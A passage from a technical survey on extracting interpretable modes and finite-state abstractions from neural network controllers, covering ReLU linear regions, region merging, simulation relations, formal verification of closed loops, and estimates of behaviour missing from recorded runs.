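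They also compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none scored better. Random clusters are easy to beat on these criteria, because one of them was how tightly the clusters pack together, which k-means optimizes.

### Response to the same input

The most direct test is to give the policy the same input in two supposed modes and see whether it responds differently. With a recurrent policy, the analyst can save hidden vectors from both modes, load each one back into the network, and feed in the same observations. Responses should be similar within each mode and different between them. The comparison within each mode matters because memory can affect actions without forming modes. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to forage in a large arena, where they first explored widely and later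 took direct routes back to food they had found. Such an agent could respond differently to the same view because it has switched from exploring to returning, or only because it remembers food in a different place.

A single input may not be enough to tell two groups apart. In the thermostat with a timer, two different counts may lead to different behavior only after several more "middle" readings, so the test needs sequences of inputs, like the suffixes in L\*. The inputs should also occur in both groups, since pairing a hidden vector with an impossible observation may produce behavior that never happens in use.

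*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that played the same task repeatedly and kept their memory between episodes. Their hidden states settled into repeating loops. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the policies soon returned to the loop, while small disturbances grew in networks with random weights. We would expect a persistent mode to recover in this way. But each loop covers a whole episode, and the regular restarts encourage repetition, so the loops don't show that a policy switches modes within an episode.

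A feedforward policy has no memory, so the response test always fails if the analyst holds the entire observation constant. The Mountain Car policy is feedforward, and its clusters are therefore regions of position and velocity. An operator may still experience modes if the display shows only the car's position, because the policy will push right or left at the same position depending on the velocity. To find hidden modes, the analyst should therefore hold constant only what the operator sees, even if the network receives more.

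## Linear regions of ReLU controllers as candidate modes

Clustering depends on which runs the analyst recorded and on settings such as the number of groups. Many feedforward policies also have a built-in division of their input space that needs no recordings and no settings. These policies consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so at any moment each unit is either on or off. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on. While the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the action $u$ is an affine function of the observation $x$:

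$$u = Fx + g$$

$F$ contains the gains, which determine how strongly the action responds to each input, and $g$ is a fixed offset. A ReLU policy is therefore exactly a piecewise affine controller, and each piece is a candidate mode.

### A network with seven regions

Consider a braking controller for a car that follows another car. Its inputs are the gap $d$ in meters and the car's own speed $s$ in meters per second, and it has three hidden units:

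$$b = 0.5\max(0,\, s-d) + 0.01\max(0,\, s-10) + \max(0,\, 5-d)$$

The output $b$ is the deceleration in m/s². One unit turns on when the car is less than a second behind the car ahead, another when the speed $s$ exceeds 10 m/s, and the third when the gap $d$ is under 5 meters. Each unit's boundary is a straight line in the plane of $d$ and $s$, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. Three units have eight on-off patterns, but one of them can't occur here, because a car going faster than 10 m/s with a gap under 5 meters is always less than a second behind.

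When only the "less than a second" unit is on, the law is

$$b = -0.5d + 0.5s$$

If the car then speeds up past 10 m/s, the speed unit turns on too and the law becomes

$$b = -0.5d + 0.51s - 0.1$$

For any network with one hidden layer, let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. If the hidden layer has weights $W_1$ and constants $c_1$, and the output layer has $W_2$ and $c_2$, then

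$$F = W_2 D W_1, \qquad g = W_2 D c_1 + c_2$$

A deeper network has one such matrix $D$ per hidden layer. Each unit also contributes an inequality for the side of its boundary that $x$ is on, and together the inequalities define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe the boundaries of units in later layers as bent, because they can change direction where they cross an earlier unit's boundary, but the regions are still convex.

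### Possible regions and visited regions

With $m$ units in a single layer and $n$ inputs, the maximum number of regions is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

For three units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A layer of 64 units has up to 2,081 regions with two inputs and 679,121 with four. A controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 inputs, which raises the maximum for the same layer to about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Single-layer networks normally reach the maximum, since randomly chosen boundaries almost never run parallel or intersect in a way that reduces the number of regions.

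The maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number for randomly chosen weights does not. Their bound on the average is roughly $N^n/n!$ for $N$ units and $n$ input dimensions, regardless of depth. They also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near $N^2/2$ and changed little during training.

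A policy can act in only one region per time step, so an episode of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,000 of HalfCheetah's $2 \times 10^{15}$ regions. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often trained policies cross from one region to another. They trained networks of 32 to 192 units on four simulated locomotion tasks, traced each policy's path through the input space, and calculated a crossing density by dividing the number of crossings by the path length and number of units. Along the final policy's path, this density rose by only about 50% during training and ended in the same range as the density along paths produced by random actions.

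These results are evidence against treating regions as modes. The number of crossings was mainly proportional to the number of units, so doubling the network's size about doubles the crossings for the same task. Cohan and colleagues also trained new networks to imitate trained HalfCheetah policies. The imitators scored similarly, but their paths crossed far fewer boundaries, even relative to path length. The imitators also started from a different kind of initial weights, which may explain part of the gap. The number of regions along a path therefore depends heavily on the network's size and training, and much less on what the robot is doing.

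### Listing regions and following them forward

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) lists a network's regions by moving from each region to its neighbors. The algorithm runs the network on one input and records the activation pattern and the inequality for each unit. Many of these inequalities are redundant. For instance, when all three units of the braking controller are on, a speed above 10 and a gap below 5 already imply that the speed exceeds the gap. The algorithm finds redundant inequalities by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Each remaining inequality defines a boundary shared with another region. Switching the unit that defines this boundary, along with any other units whose boundaries coincide with it, gives the neighbor's activation pattern. The algorithm repeats these steps until it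 finds no new patterns.

An affine law turns a polyhedron into another polyhedron, so the program can compute exactly which outputs a region produces. It can also work backwards from an unwanted output to all the inputs that cause it. Vincent and Schwager did this for networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks, the program found a violation in 0.01 seconds, and for two others it proved in 20 and 32 seconds that none exists.

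To follow a closed loop, the program also needs a model of the plant. If the plant obeys $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, then within one region the loop obeys

$$x_{t+1} = (A + BF)x_t + Bg$$

Vincent and Schwager trained a second ReLU network to imitate a nonlinear plant and joined it to the controller network. The results are exact for the imitation, which may differ from the real plant. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of steps. Their model of an oscillator had 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten.

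### The parallel with model predictive control

Control engineers used piecewise affine controllers before they used neural networks this way. To choose each action, model predictive control plans several steps ahead, minimizing a cost within limits on the state and actions, and carries out only the first step. Explicit model predictive control solves this problem in advance for every state. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the result is a continuous piecewise affine law, and *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) notes that computing it becomes exponentially harder as the problem grows. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) applies the technique to turning a satellite. The controller finds the region $H_i x \le K_i$ that contains the current state and applies that region's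 law.

*Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a ReLU network of known size can exactly reproduce any explicit law of this kind. But the regions of the law and the regions of a trained network have different meanings. In explicit model predictive control, each region corresponds to a set of limits that the plan has reached, so an engineer might name one "left thruster at maximum". In a trained network, each region corresponds to a set of units that are on, which usually have no names.

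### Are regions modes?

A full list of regions includes the control law behind every response, however rarely the policy uses it, whereas clustering can miss rare responses. Each law is also exact rather than averaged over examples. However, the list describes only the controller. The next region depends on the plant, and states in the same region may move to different regions, so proving anything about the closed loop from these regions takes further work.

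Most boundaries also make no difference an operator could notice. In the braking controller, crossing 10 m/s changes the law, but at 12 m/s with a gap of 8 meters the old law gives a deceleration of 2.00 m/s² and the new one 2.02. A ReLU network is continuous, so the command never jumps at the boundary between two laws. To switch a heater on almost instantly, a ReLU network would need a thin region with a very steep law, and the mode change would happen inside that region.

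One maneuver can pass through many regions. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes a four-legged robot's policy as many local pieces, each correcting small deviations around a different part of the same walking motion. By contrast, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides a HalfCheetah policy's running into interpretable phases, which are much closer to what an operator would call modes.

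Less obviously, a single affine law can cover two maneuvers. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, approximated a Mountain Car policy with three linear laws. The law for the middle of the valley is

$$\text{force} = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. At $x = -0.573$, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it up the left hill. When it comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.02, the force is +0.29, which pushes it to the right. Backing up and accelerating towards the goal are the two things an observer would most want to tell apart, and both follow the same law.

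The same mismatch occurs in policies that choose from a list of actions. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also analyzes these policies through their regions. The network computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. Each score is affine within a region, so the top two scores can tie along a line inside it. The chosen action changes across that line, but it may stay the same when the input crosses into the next region.

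Finally, the regions of a feedforward network can't represent memory. A recurrent ReLU network has regions in the combined space of inputs and hidden states, but one region can contain hidden states that store different information. The thermostat with the timer counts "middle" readings by adding 0.02 to one unit. The same affine rule applies at each count, so all five counts can be in one region. A machine with one state per region would then have the same conflicting transitions on "middle" as the machine that k-means produced with two groups.

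### Merging regions with similar gains

To get a usable number of modes, an analyst has to merge regions, and the obvious choice is neighbors with nearly the same linear law. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) repeatedly joins adjacent regions with similar gains and offsets, then fits a new linear law to each group. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) merge two neighboring regions of a simplified policy if no number in their laws differs by more than a threshold. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) clusters the regions of trained networks and finds that such merging can lose little accuracy.

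The merged controller is no longer exact, and similar gains don't guarantee similar actions. The two braking laws differ by 0.02 m/s² at 12 m/s but by 0.4 m/s² at 50 m/s. The comparison also depends on the units, because a gain per kilometer is a thousand times the same gain per meter. A long chain of small differences can also put two very different laws in one group, a problem Weiss and colleagues also had with their tolerance for probabilities.

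The later paper by Deproost and colleagues shows how far such simplification can go. They skip the network's own regions and fit linear laws directly to recorded actions. Each law has a center, and the controller applies the law whose center is nearest to the current state. The method adds centers where the policy's critic, a network that estimates future scores, gives the simplified action a low value. These are averages over 20 runs:

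| Task | Score of original policy | Score of linear laws | Number of laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

Unlike six laws, 117 are too many to name, and on the walker they lose more than a quarter of the score. The number of laws also depends partly on the settings. Increasing the minimum distance between centers from 0.1 to 0.3 gave the three-law version of the Mountain Car policy. The critic's value can be low because the situation is bad whatever the controller does, so some of the extra laws may mark difficult situations where the policy behaves quite simply.

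### Merging saturated regions

Actuators have limits, and a controller at its limit gives the same command whatever the exact state. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, show that two additional ReLU layers can build the limits into the network:

$$u_{\text{sat}} = u_{\min} + \max\big(0,\; u_{\max} - u_{\min} - \max(0,\; u_{\max} - u)\big)$$

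For a single command, every region above the upper limit then has the law $F = 0$, $g = u_{\max}$, and the analyst can merge them all without changing any command. This may remove many regions. *Accelerated Nonlinear Model Predictive Control by Exploiting Saturation* (2020) reports that saturated regions can make up a large part of the states a predictive controller handles. The resulting modes, such as "full braking", are easy to name. The modes Lu and Liu found in their underwater platform were of this kind.

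This merge loses the reason for the command. The braking controller may brake fully because the gap is tiny or because the car is going much too fast, and a driver would expect it to release the brakes at different moments in the two cases. The merged region may also consist of several separate pieces. States where the command falls between its limits still need to be grouped some other way.

### Merging by where the system settles

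If the analyst has a model of the plant, regions can also be merged according to where the closed loop ends up. A fixed point is a state that the loop maps to itself. Within a region, it solves

$$x^* = (A + BF)x^* + Bg$$

If the solution lies inside the region and all eigenvalues of $A + BF$ have magnitude below 1, nearby states converge to it.

Vincent and Schwager analyzed an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. They represented the closed loop of camera, controller and aircraft as a single ReLU network with two inputs, the sideways position and the heading error. Listing the network's 93,298 linear regions took 44 hours, but the loop had only three fixed points, two of them stable. They worked backwards for 51 steps from each stable point and found large sets of starting states that are certain to converge to it. This reduces tens of thousands of regions to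 two candidate modes and a remainder. It also shows that the same controller can settle in two different steady states, which an operator would want to know.

Merging regions by destination doesn't help when a loop has only one equilibrium, because it leaves a single mode. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) constructs stability proofs for ReLU loops of this kind. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) points out that a network may fail the paper's stability test and still behave well, so failing the test doesn't show that a region belongs to a different mode.

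Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use fixed points to decide which regions of a recurrent network can be merged. They replace selected ReLUs with linear units, which removes those units' boundaries, and reject any merge that would put two fixed points in the same region. Under mild conditions a region contains at most one fixed point, so a network with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions. Replacing units changes what the network computes, so the smaller graph is only a candidate until retraining produces a network that works. On a task that required remembering two bits, an average of about 92% of candidates succeeded, compared with 48% of networks trained at the small size from the start. On a chaotic system with nine fixed points, only 8% of candidates succeeded. A successful candidate is still a new network, and the original may behave differently.

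Tamura and Tanaka's rule preserves modes that can last indefinitely, such as a stored bit, but not modes that end by themselves. With the timer, the thermostat's Heating mode has no fixed point while the readings stay in the middle band, because the heater eventually turns off. Rushby's autopilot has a similar mode, ALT CAP, which lasts only until the aircraft levels off. If the pilot does nothing, a climb with the capture armed and a climb in ALT CAP both end in level flight at the target altitude. Merging by destination would therefore combine them into the single "capture active" state of the pilot's mental model, and comparing the merged abstraction with that model would reveal no problem.

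## When a property of the extracted machine holds for the network

A model checker analyzes only the extracted machine, so it may miss a surprise in the network, as it would for the autopilot if extraction merged ALT CAP with an armed capture. It may also find a surprise that the network cannot produce. Which results carry over depends on how the machine's behavior relates to that of the real system, meaning the network alone or the closed loop.

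### Agreement, simulation and bisimulation

The weakest relation is agreement on tests, where the machine and the system give the same outputs on every input sequence tested. Their outputs may still differ on other sequences.

Simulation covers every sequence. A machine simulates a system if we can pair the system's states with the machine's states so that:

- every initial state of the system has a partner among the machine's initial states;
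- paired states have the same output;
- if $s$ and $q$ are a pair and the system can move from $s$ to $s'$ on some input, the machine can move from $q$ to a partner of $s'$ on the same input.

The machine can then match every step the system takes, so it is an over-approximation. It may also have runs that the system lacks. Bisimulation rules these out by also requiring the third condition in the other direction.

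The two relations are the same for deterministic machines. If the machine and the network each have exactly one next state for every input, a pairing that works in one direction also works in the other. L\* and voting over transitions both produce deterministic machines, so a machine extracted by either method is an over-approximation only if it matches the network exactly. A machine that simplifies the network's behavior and still includes all of it needs two or more transitions for some inputs.

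### Why safety properties carry over

Suppose a machine simulates a system and can't reach any bad state, where "bad" depends only on the output. For any run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the system, the machine has an initial state $q_0$ paired with $s_0$, can move from there to some $q_1$ paired with $s_1$, and so on up to $q_n$. Paired states have the same output, so $s_n$ is not bad because $q_n$ is not bad. The system therefore can't reach a bad state either.

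In an under-approximation, every run of the machine is also a run of the system. If the machine reaches a bad state, the same inputs take the system there, so every counterexample is real. But finding no counterexample doesn't show that the system is safe, because the system may have runs that the machine lacks.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, give a more general theorem about over-approximations. It covers properties that concern every possible run, including some about the future, such as "the traffic light always turns red again". Rushby limits his version to safety properties, which makes sense for systems that can get stuck, because a model with extra behaviors may keep going where the real system stops.

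When the extracted machine over-approximates the network, a claim that something is possible may hold for the machine without holding for the network. For example, "the pilot can always get back to manual control" may be true of the machine only because it has a transition that the real system lacks.

### What sampling and merging do

A tree of recorded runs with nothing merged is an under-approximation, because every path in it has happened. Merging states gives an over-approximation, provided that the merged state keeps every transition of the original states. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the transition from green to yellow becomes a transition from "go" to itself. The merged light can then stay at "go" forever, which the real light can't do.

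Most extraction methods start from a sample and then merge, so the result is generally neither kind of approximation. For example, after one "cold" reading and five "middle" readings, the two-state machine for the thermostat with a timer predicts that the heater is on. The thermostat can't produce that run, and the machine lacks the real run, in which the heater is off.

| Error in the machine | Example | Effect on a search for surprises |
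|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | No recorded run stays in the middle band long enough for the timer to turn the heater off | Missed hazard |
| Invented transition | The merged traffic light can stay at "go" | False alarm |
| Wrongly merged states | An armed capture and ALT CAP become one state | Either |

The last error can cause a missed surprise or a false alarm, because selecting VERT SPD keeps an armed capture but cancels one in ALT CAP. If the merged state has only the arrow that keeps the capture, the search misses the cancellation in ALT CAP. If it has both arrows, the search may report that a pilot can lose the capture by arming it and immediately selecting VERT SPD, even though that sequence is harmless on the real autopilot.

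Running the counterexample on the network exposes a false alarm, but a missed hazard leaves the analyst with nothing to run.

### High fidelity with a missing mode

The two-state machine lacks the thermostat's timer, but its final output is wrong for at most one random sequence in 486, so its fidelity is at least 99.79%.

The same thing can happen with realistic tests. Suppose an autopilot chooses one action per second, and a team compares it with an extracted machine over 1,000 one-hour flights, or 3.6 million actions. One mode occurs in one flight out of 20 and lasts a minute, so it accounts for 3,000 actions. A machine that lacks this mode and gets all of those actions wrong, but no others, has a fidelity of 99.92%. Fidelity is even higher if the autopilot often chooses the same actions in the missing mode as in another, which would also make the mode harder for a pilot to notice. A statistical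 guarantee based on random tests doesn't help, because it also weighs errors by how often they occur.

### Comparing a network with an automaton exactly

Comparing two DFAs takes polynomial time, as Marzouk notes. But Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent. The networks in their proof use ReLUs and assign a probability to every string.

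The proof relies on an earlier result that such a network can carry out any computation, because a single unit can store a stack of symbols in the digits of its value. One unit stays at 0 while the computation runs and changes to 1 if it halts. While this unit is 0, the network gives equal probabilities to adding another $a$ and ending the string. Once it is 1, the probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to an automaton with one state and one symbol exactly when the computation never halts, and no algorithm can determine for every computation whether it halts.

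So no algorithm can compute a distance between any such network and automaton, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. Nor can an algorithm decide in general whether a network gives any string in an automaton's language a probability above a chosen threshold, so no universal check for forbidden sequences is possible.

The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits, whereas a network on a real computer has finitely many states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. It is usually impractical because there are so many states. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that comparing only strings up to a maximum length is EXP-hard, so the worst case takes exponential time. This is partly because they write the maximum length in binary, where one more digit doubles the length.

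An approximate comparison is possible if the network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. A program can check whether the two models' probabilities for any string differ by more than $c$ by going through strings until those checked have a total probability of at least $1-c$ under each model. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ under both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than $c$. With a limit on string length, this problem is NP-hard even for a network that needs only two bits per number. But the proof uses a network without memory and a nondeterministic automaton, so it is weaker evidence about the difficulty of comparing a network with a deterministic machine.

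The measure is also a poor fit for mode confusion. With $c = 0.001$, a sequence that both models produce less than once in a thousand runs does not count as a difference, even if one model never produces it.

### Building an over-approximation from cells

Instead of extracting a machine and then trying to prove it correct, an analyst with a model of the plant can build an over-approximation directly:

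1. Divide the possible states of the plant into cells.
2. For each cell, calculate bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the cell.
3. Use the plant model to find a region that contains every state the loop could reach from the cell in one step.
4. Add a transition to every cell that overlaps this region.

Pairing each state with the cell that contains it gives a simulation relation, so safety properties of the extracted machine also hold for the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds such a machine for a robot that steers by laser measurements.

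One dimension is enough to see how this works. Suppose a room loses one degree per minute, and a learned controller with a single ReLU adds $u$ degrees per minute at temperature $x$:

$$u = 0.5\max(0,\, 22 - x), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - 1 + u$$

We want to know whether a room that starts at 18 degrees or more, but below 22, can ever reach 22. Three cells give this machine, in which each cell includes its lower limit but not its upper one:

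| Cell | Heating per minute | Next temperature | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 | 2 to 4 | 15 to 21 | 14–18, 18–22 |
| 18–22 | 0 to 2 | 17 to 23 | all three |
| 22–26 | 0 | 21 to 25 | 18–22, 22–26 |

According to the middle row, the room might reach 22 degrees, but this counterexample is spurious. The upper limit of 23 combines the highest temperature in the cell with the strongest heating, but the heating is strongest at the lowest temperature. The actual next temperature is $10 + 0.5x$, which lies between 19 and 21.

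Splitting the middle cell at 20 removes the problem. From 18–20, the next temperature is between 18 and 21, and from 20–22 it is between 19 and 22. Neither cell has an arrow that leaves the 18–22 range, so the temperature stays there forever. The other two cells can stay as they are.

An analyst can also start from an extracted machine, because its states already divide the network's hidden states into cells. Each missing arrow is a claim that no hidden state in one cell can move to another cell on a given input, and a verifier can try to prove it. For the original two-mode thermostat, the claim that Heating stays on after every "middle" reading is false, since a hidden state of 0.1 and a reading of 20.5 turn the heater off. The claim becomes provable if Heating means $h \ge 0.95$ and "middle" means 19.1 to 20.9 degrees, because the next hidden state is then at least $\tanh(100 \times 0.05)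 = \tanh(5)$, or about 0.9999. The excluded hidden states then need their own state and the excluded readings need their own symbols, and the machine must include every arrow for them that the verifier can't rule out.

### Cost and refinement

Dividing each of six variables into 100 intervals gives $10^{12}$ cells. At a thousandth of a second per cell, calculating the transitions takes about 32 years. A recurrent controller needs even more cells, because its hidden state has to be divided too. Dividing each of fifty hidden units into two intervals gives about $10^{15}$ cells, before dividing the plant's own variables.

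Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement limits the number of abstract states by starting with a coarse machine and splitting states only where necessary, as in the heating example. In the version by Clarke and colleagues, a model checker looks for a counterexample in the coarse machine. If it finds one, the program checks whether the real system can follow it. If the real system can't, the program splits an abstract state to remove that counterexample, then runs the model checker again. Finding the split that adds the fewest states is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that gives good but not always optimal splits. After three refinements, the program found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two other model checkers had failed to verify.

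*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies this idea to the network instead of the plant's states. Its method merges neurons so that the smaller network's output can exceed the original's but never fall below it. When a spurious counterexample appears, the method splits off a neuron that contributed to the excess.

Refinement eventually ends for a finite design, but continuous cells can keep splitting forever. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine discrete and continuous behavior. A controller may be safe even if a program can't certify it.

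Taking smaller time steps can make matters worse. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) set out to prove that an aircraft steered by camera images stays on the runway while taxiing. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, divided its sideways position and heading error into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. They then varied how often the controller acts:

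| Commands per second | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

The proof fails when control is more frequent, even though this usually improves steering. At 100 commands per second, the aircraft moves only 5 centimeters between commands, but the machine rounds each move outward to whole cells. The rounding errors add up until the aircraft appears able to drift off the runway from any position on it.

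ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues raised the share back to 84% by treating the control as continuous. They approximated the network in each cell with a linear law plus an error margin, which keeps the link between state and command that was lost in the heating example. But verification tools could neither prove nor refute the margins for about 80% of the cells, so the 84% is not fully proved. Most of the remaining checks confirmed the margin, and a few found errors about 5% above it. Widening every margin by 10% reduced the share to 83%.

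### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for programs that verify closed loops with neural controllers. In 2026, four programs attempted 12 problems. The controllers were all feedforward networks with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, except that one program was faster.

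All four programs proved in under four seconds that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, one program took 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes with the starting states divided into 1,024 boxes, and a third succeeded only for a much smaller set of starting states. For balancing a pole on a cart, the only proof covered starting ranges 40% of their original width in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume. No program solved a spacecraft docking problem whose safety condition is nonlinear.

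These programs generally follow a limited set of starting states for a few seconds. A search for mode confusion needs the transitions from every reachable state, including those that follow unusual operator actions.

One competition problem does include an operator, a pilot who receives instructions such as "do not descend" from a collision-avoidance system and may respond with any of several accelerations. The rules allow programs that can't handle all these choices to assume a single strategy for the pilot. In one case, an aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. Two programs proved this case safe for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation for a pilot who always accelerates towards the other aircraft. Fixing the pilot's choices makes the model an under-approximation, so the violation is real, but the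 safety proof applies only to a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration.

Most verification programs work forwards from the starting states. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine this with a backward search. To prove that a loop avoids danger, they over-approximate the states that might lead to it, and to prove that the loop reaches its goal, they under-approximate the states that are certain to lead there.

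Verifying a controller that uses a camera also requires a model of what the camera sees. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a generative network that produces images for each state under varying conditions, such as different lighting. Their program first runs simulations to find failures, then reserves the analyses that need the most computation for cells still undecided. On an emergency-braking problem with grayscale images, it classified every cell as safe or unsafe, whereas an earlier verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. With color images, it classified over 80%. Some of the classified cells are unsafe, and a single failing run is enough to mark a whole cell that way. The proofs for the other cells concern the generated images, so they apply to a real vehicle only to the extent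 that its camera would produce the same images.

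## What observed behaviour leaves out

The proofs in the previous section need a model of the plant and a controller small enough to analyze. Without these, an analyst has to build the machine from logs of real operation or from rollouts, which are runs of the policy in a simulator. Such a machine has gaps wherever the recordings do, and recordings have gaps for four main reasons.

The simplest is that some situations are rare. If a situation has a 1 in $K$ chance of arising on each flight, the probability that $n$ flights all miss it is, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives it,

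$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n \approx \exp(-n/K)$$

A situation that arises once in 5,000 flights has about a 13% chance of being absent from 10,000 recorded flights. Recording 15,000 flights reduces that chance to 5%.

Operators also leave some actions untried. The captain in Rushby's example turned the vertical speed wheel while the autopilot was leveling off. If crews learn never to do that, the logs won't show what the wheel does then, however many flights they contain.

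A policy can also avoid parts of its own state space. The braking controller with seven regions has a separate response for gaps under 5 meters. If it normally brakes early enough to stay farther back, its rollouts never include that response, and a better policy's rollouts leave out more of these states. The car may still end up that close when another driver cuts in.

Finally, conditions change after deployment. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) distinguish four patterns of change in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*. A software update would be a sudden change, and the arrival of winter would be a recurring one. A new procedure that spreads from one airline to the rest would be gradual, and many small changes to a route network would be incremental.

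Recording more flights of the same kind helps only with rare situations. Filling the other gaps requires deliberate tests of operator actions, runs that start in states the policy wouldn't reach, and new recordings after deployment.

### Estimating the probability of something new

It is possible to estimate how much a recording has missed from how often it contains things exactly once. Suppose an analyst has recorded 1,000 mode changes of an autopilot with the same four pitch modes as Rushby's:

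| From | To | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| ALT CAP | ALT HLD | 299 |
| ALT HLD | VERT SPD | 192 |
| VERT SPD | ALT CAP | 190 |
| ALT HLD | IAS | 110 |
| IAS | ALT CAP | 110 |
| VERT SPD | IAS | 48 |
| IAS | VERT SPD | 47 |
| VERT SPD | ALT HLD | 2 |
| ALT CAP | VERT SPD | 1 |
| IAS | ALT HLD | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

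where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. Here it is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. To see why this works, remove one of the 1,000 observations at random. The chance that its kind doesn't occur among the other 999 is exactly 2/1,000. The formula is therefore an unbiased estimate for a sample one smaller than the real one, as Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain.

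At ten mode changes per flight, we would expect to see a kind of change not yet recorded about once in 50 flights. Imenkamp and colleagues also estimate the total number of kinds with a formula called Chao1. It adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of kinds seen, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here it gives 10 + 2 = 12, which matches the twelve changes possible between four modes. The two missing changes are ALT HLD to ALT CAP and ALT CAP to IAS, and the second can cancel a capture just as the captain's turn of the wheel did.

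The match is this close because of the numbers in the example, and real estimates are rougher. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about $0.61/n$ for the least favorable distribution. With 1,000 observations, that gives a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, more than ten times the estimate, though the error is probably much smaller when a few common kinds dominate, as they do here. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find a better estimator for each sample, which reduced the mean squared error to roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, a modest improvement.

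The estimate can also mislead. If nothing in a small sample happens to occur exactly once, the estimate is zero, which Imenkamp and colleagues warn will look like full coverage. The formula also assumes that future behaviour will resemble the recording, so it gives no information about actions that crews have avoided so far but might take later.

Software testers use the same estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats the probability that the next test finds something new as a measure of the risk that remains when testing stops. In one of its examples, a fuzzing campaign fed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 100 hours, a simple estimate of that probability was about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per input. Flights are too slow and expensive to produce an estimate that low.

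More data also helps surprisingly little if there are many rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each arising once in a million flights, so about 1% of flights involve one. After 100,000 flights, a team will have recorded about 950 of them, but the next flight will still have about a 0.9% chance of involving a new one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this point about road vehicles. If the events that trigger dangerous behavior are distributed this way, finding enough of them to justify high confidence may be prohibitively expensive.

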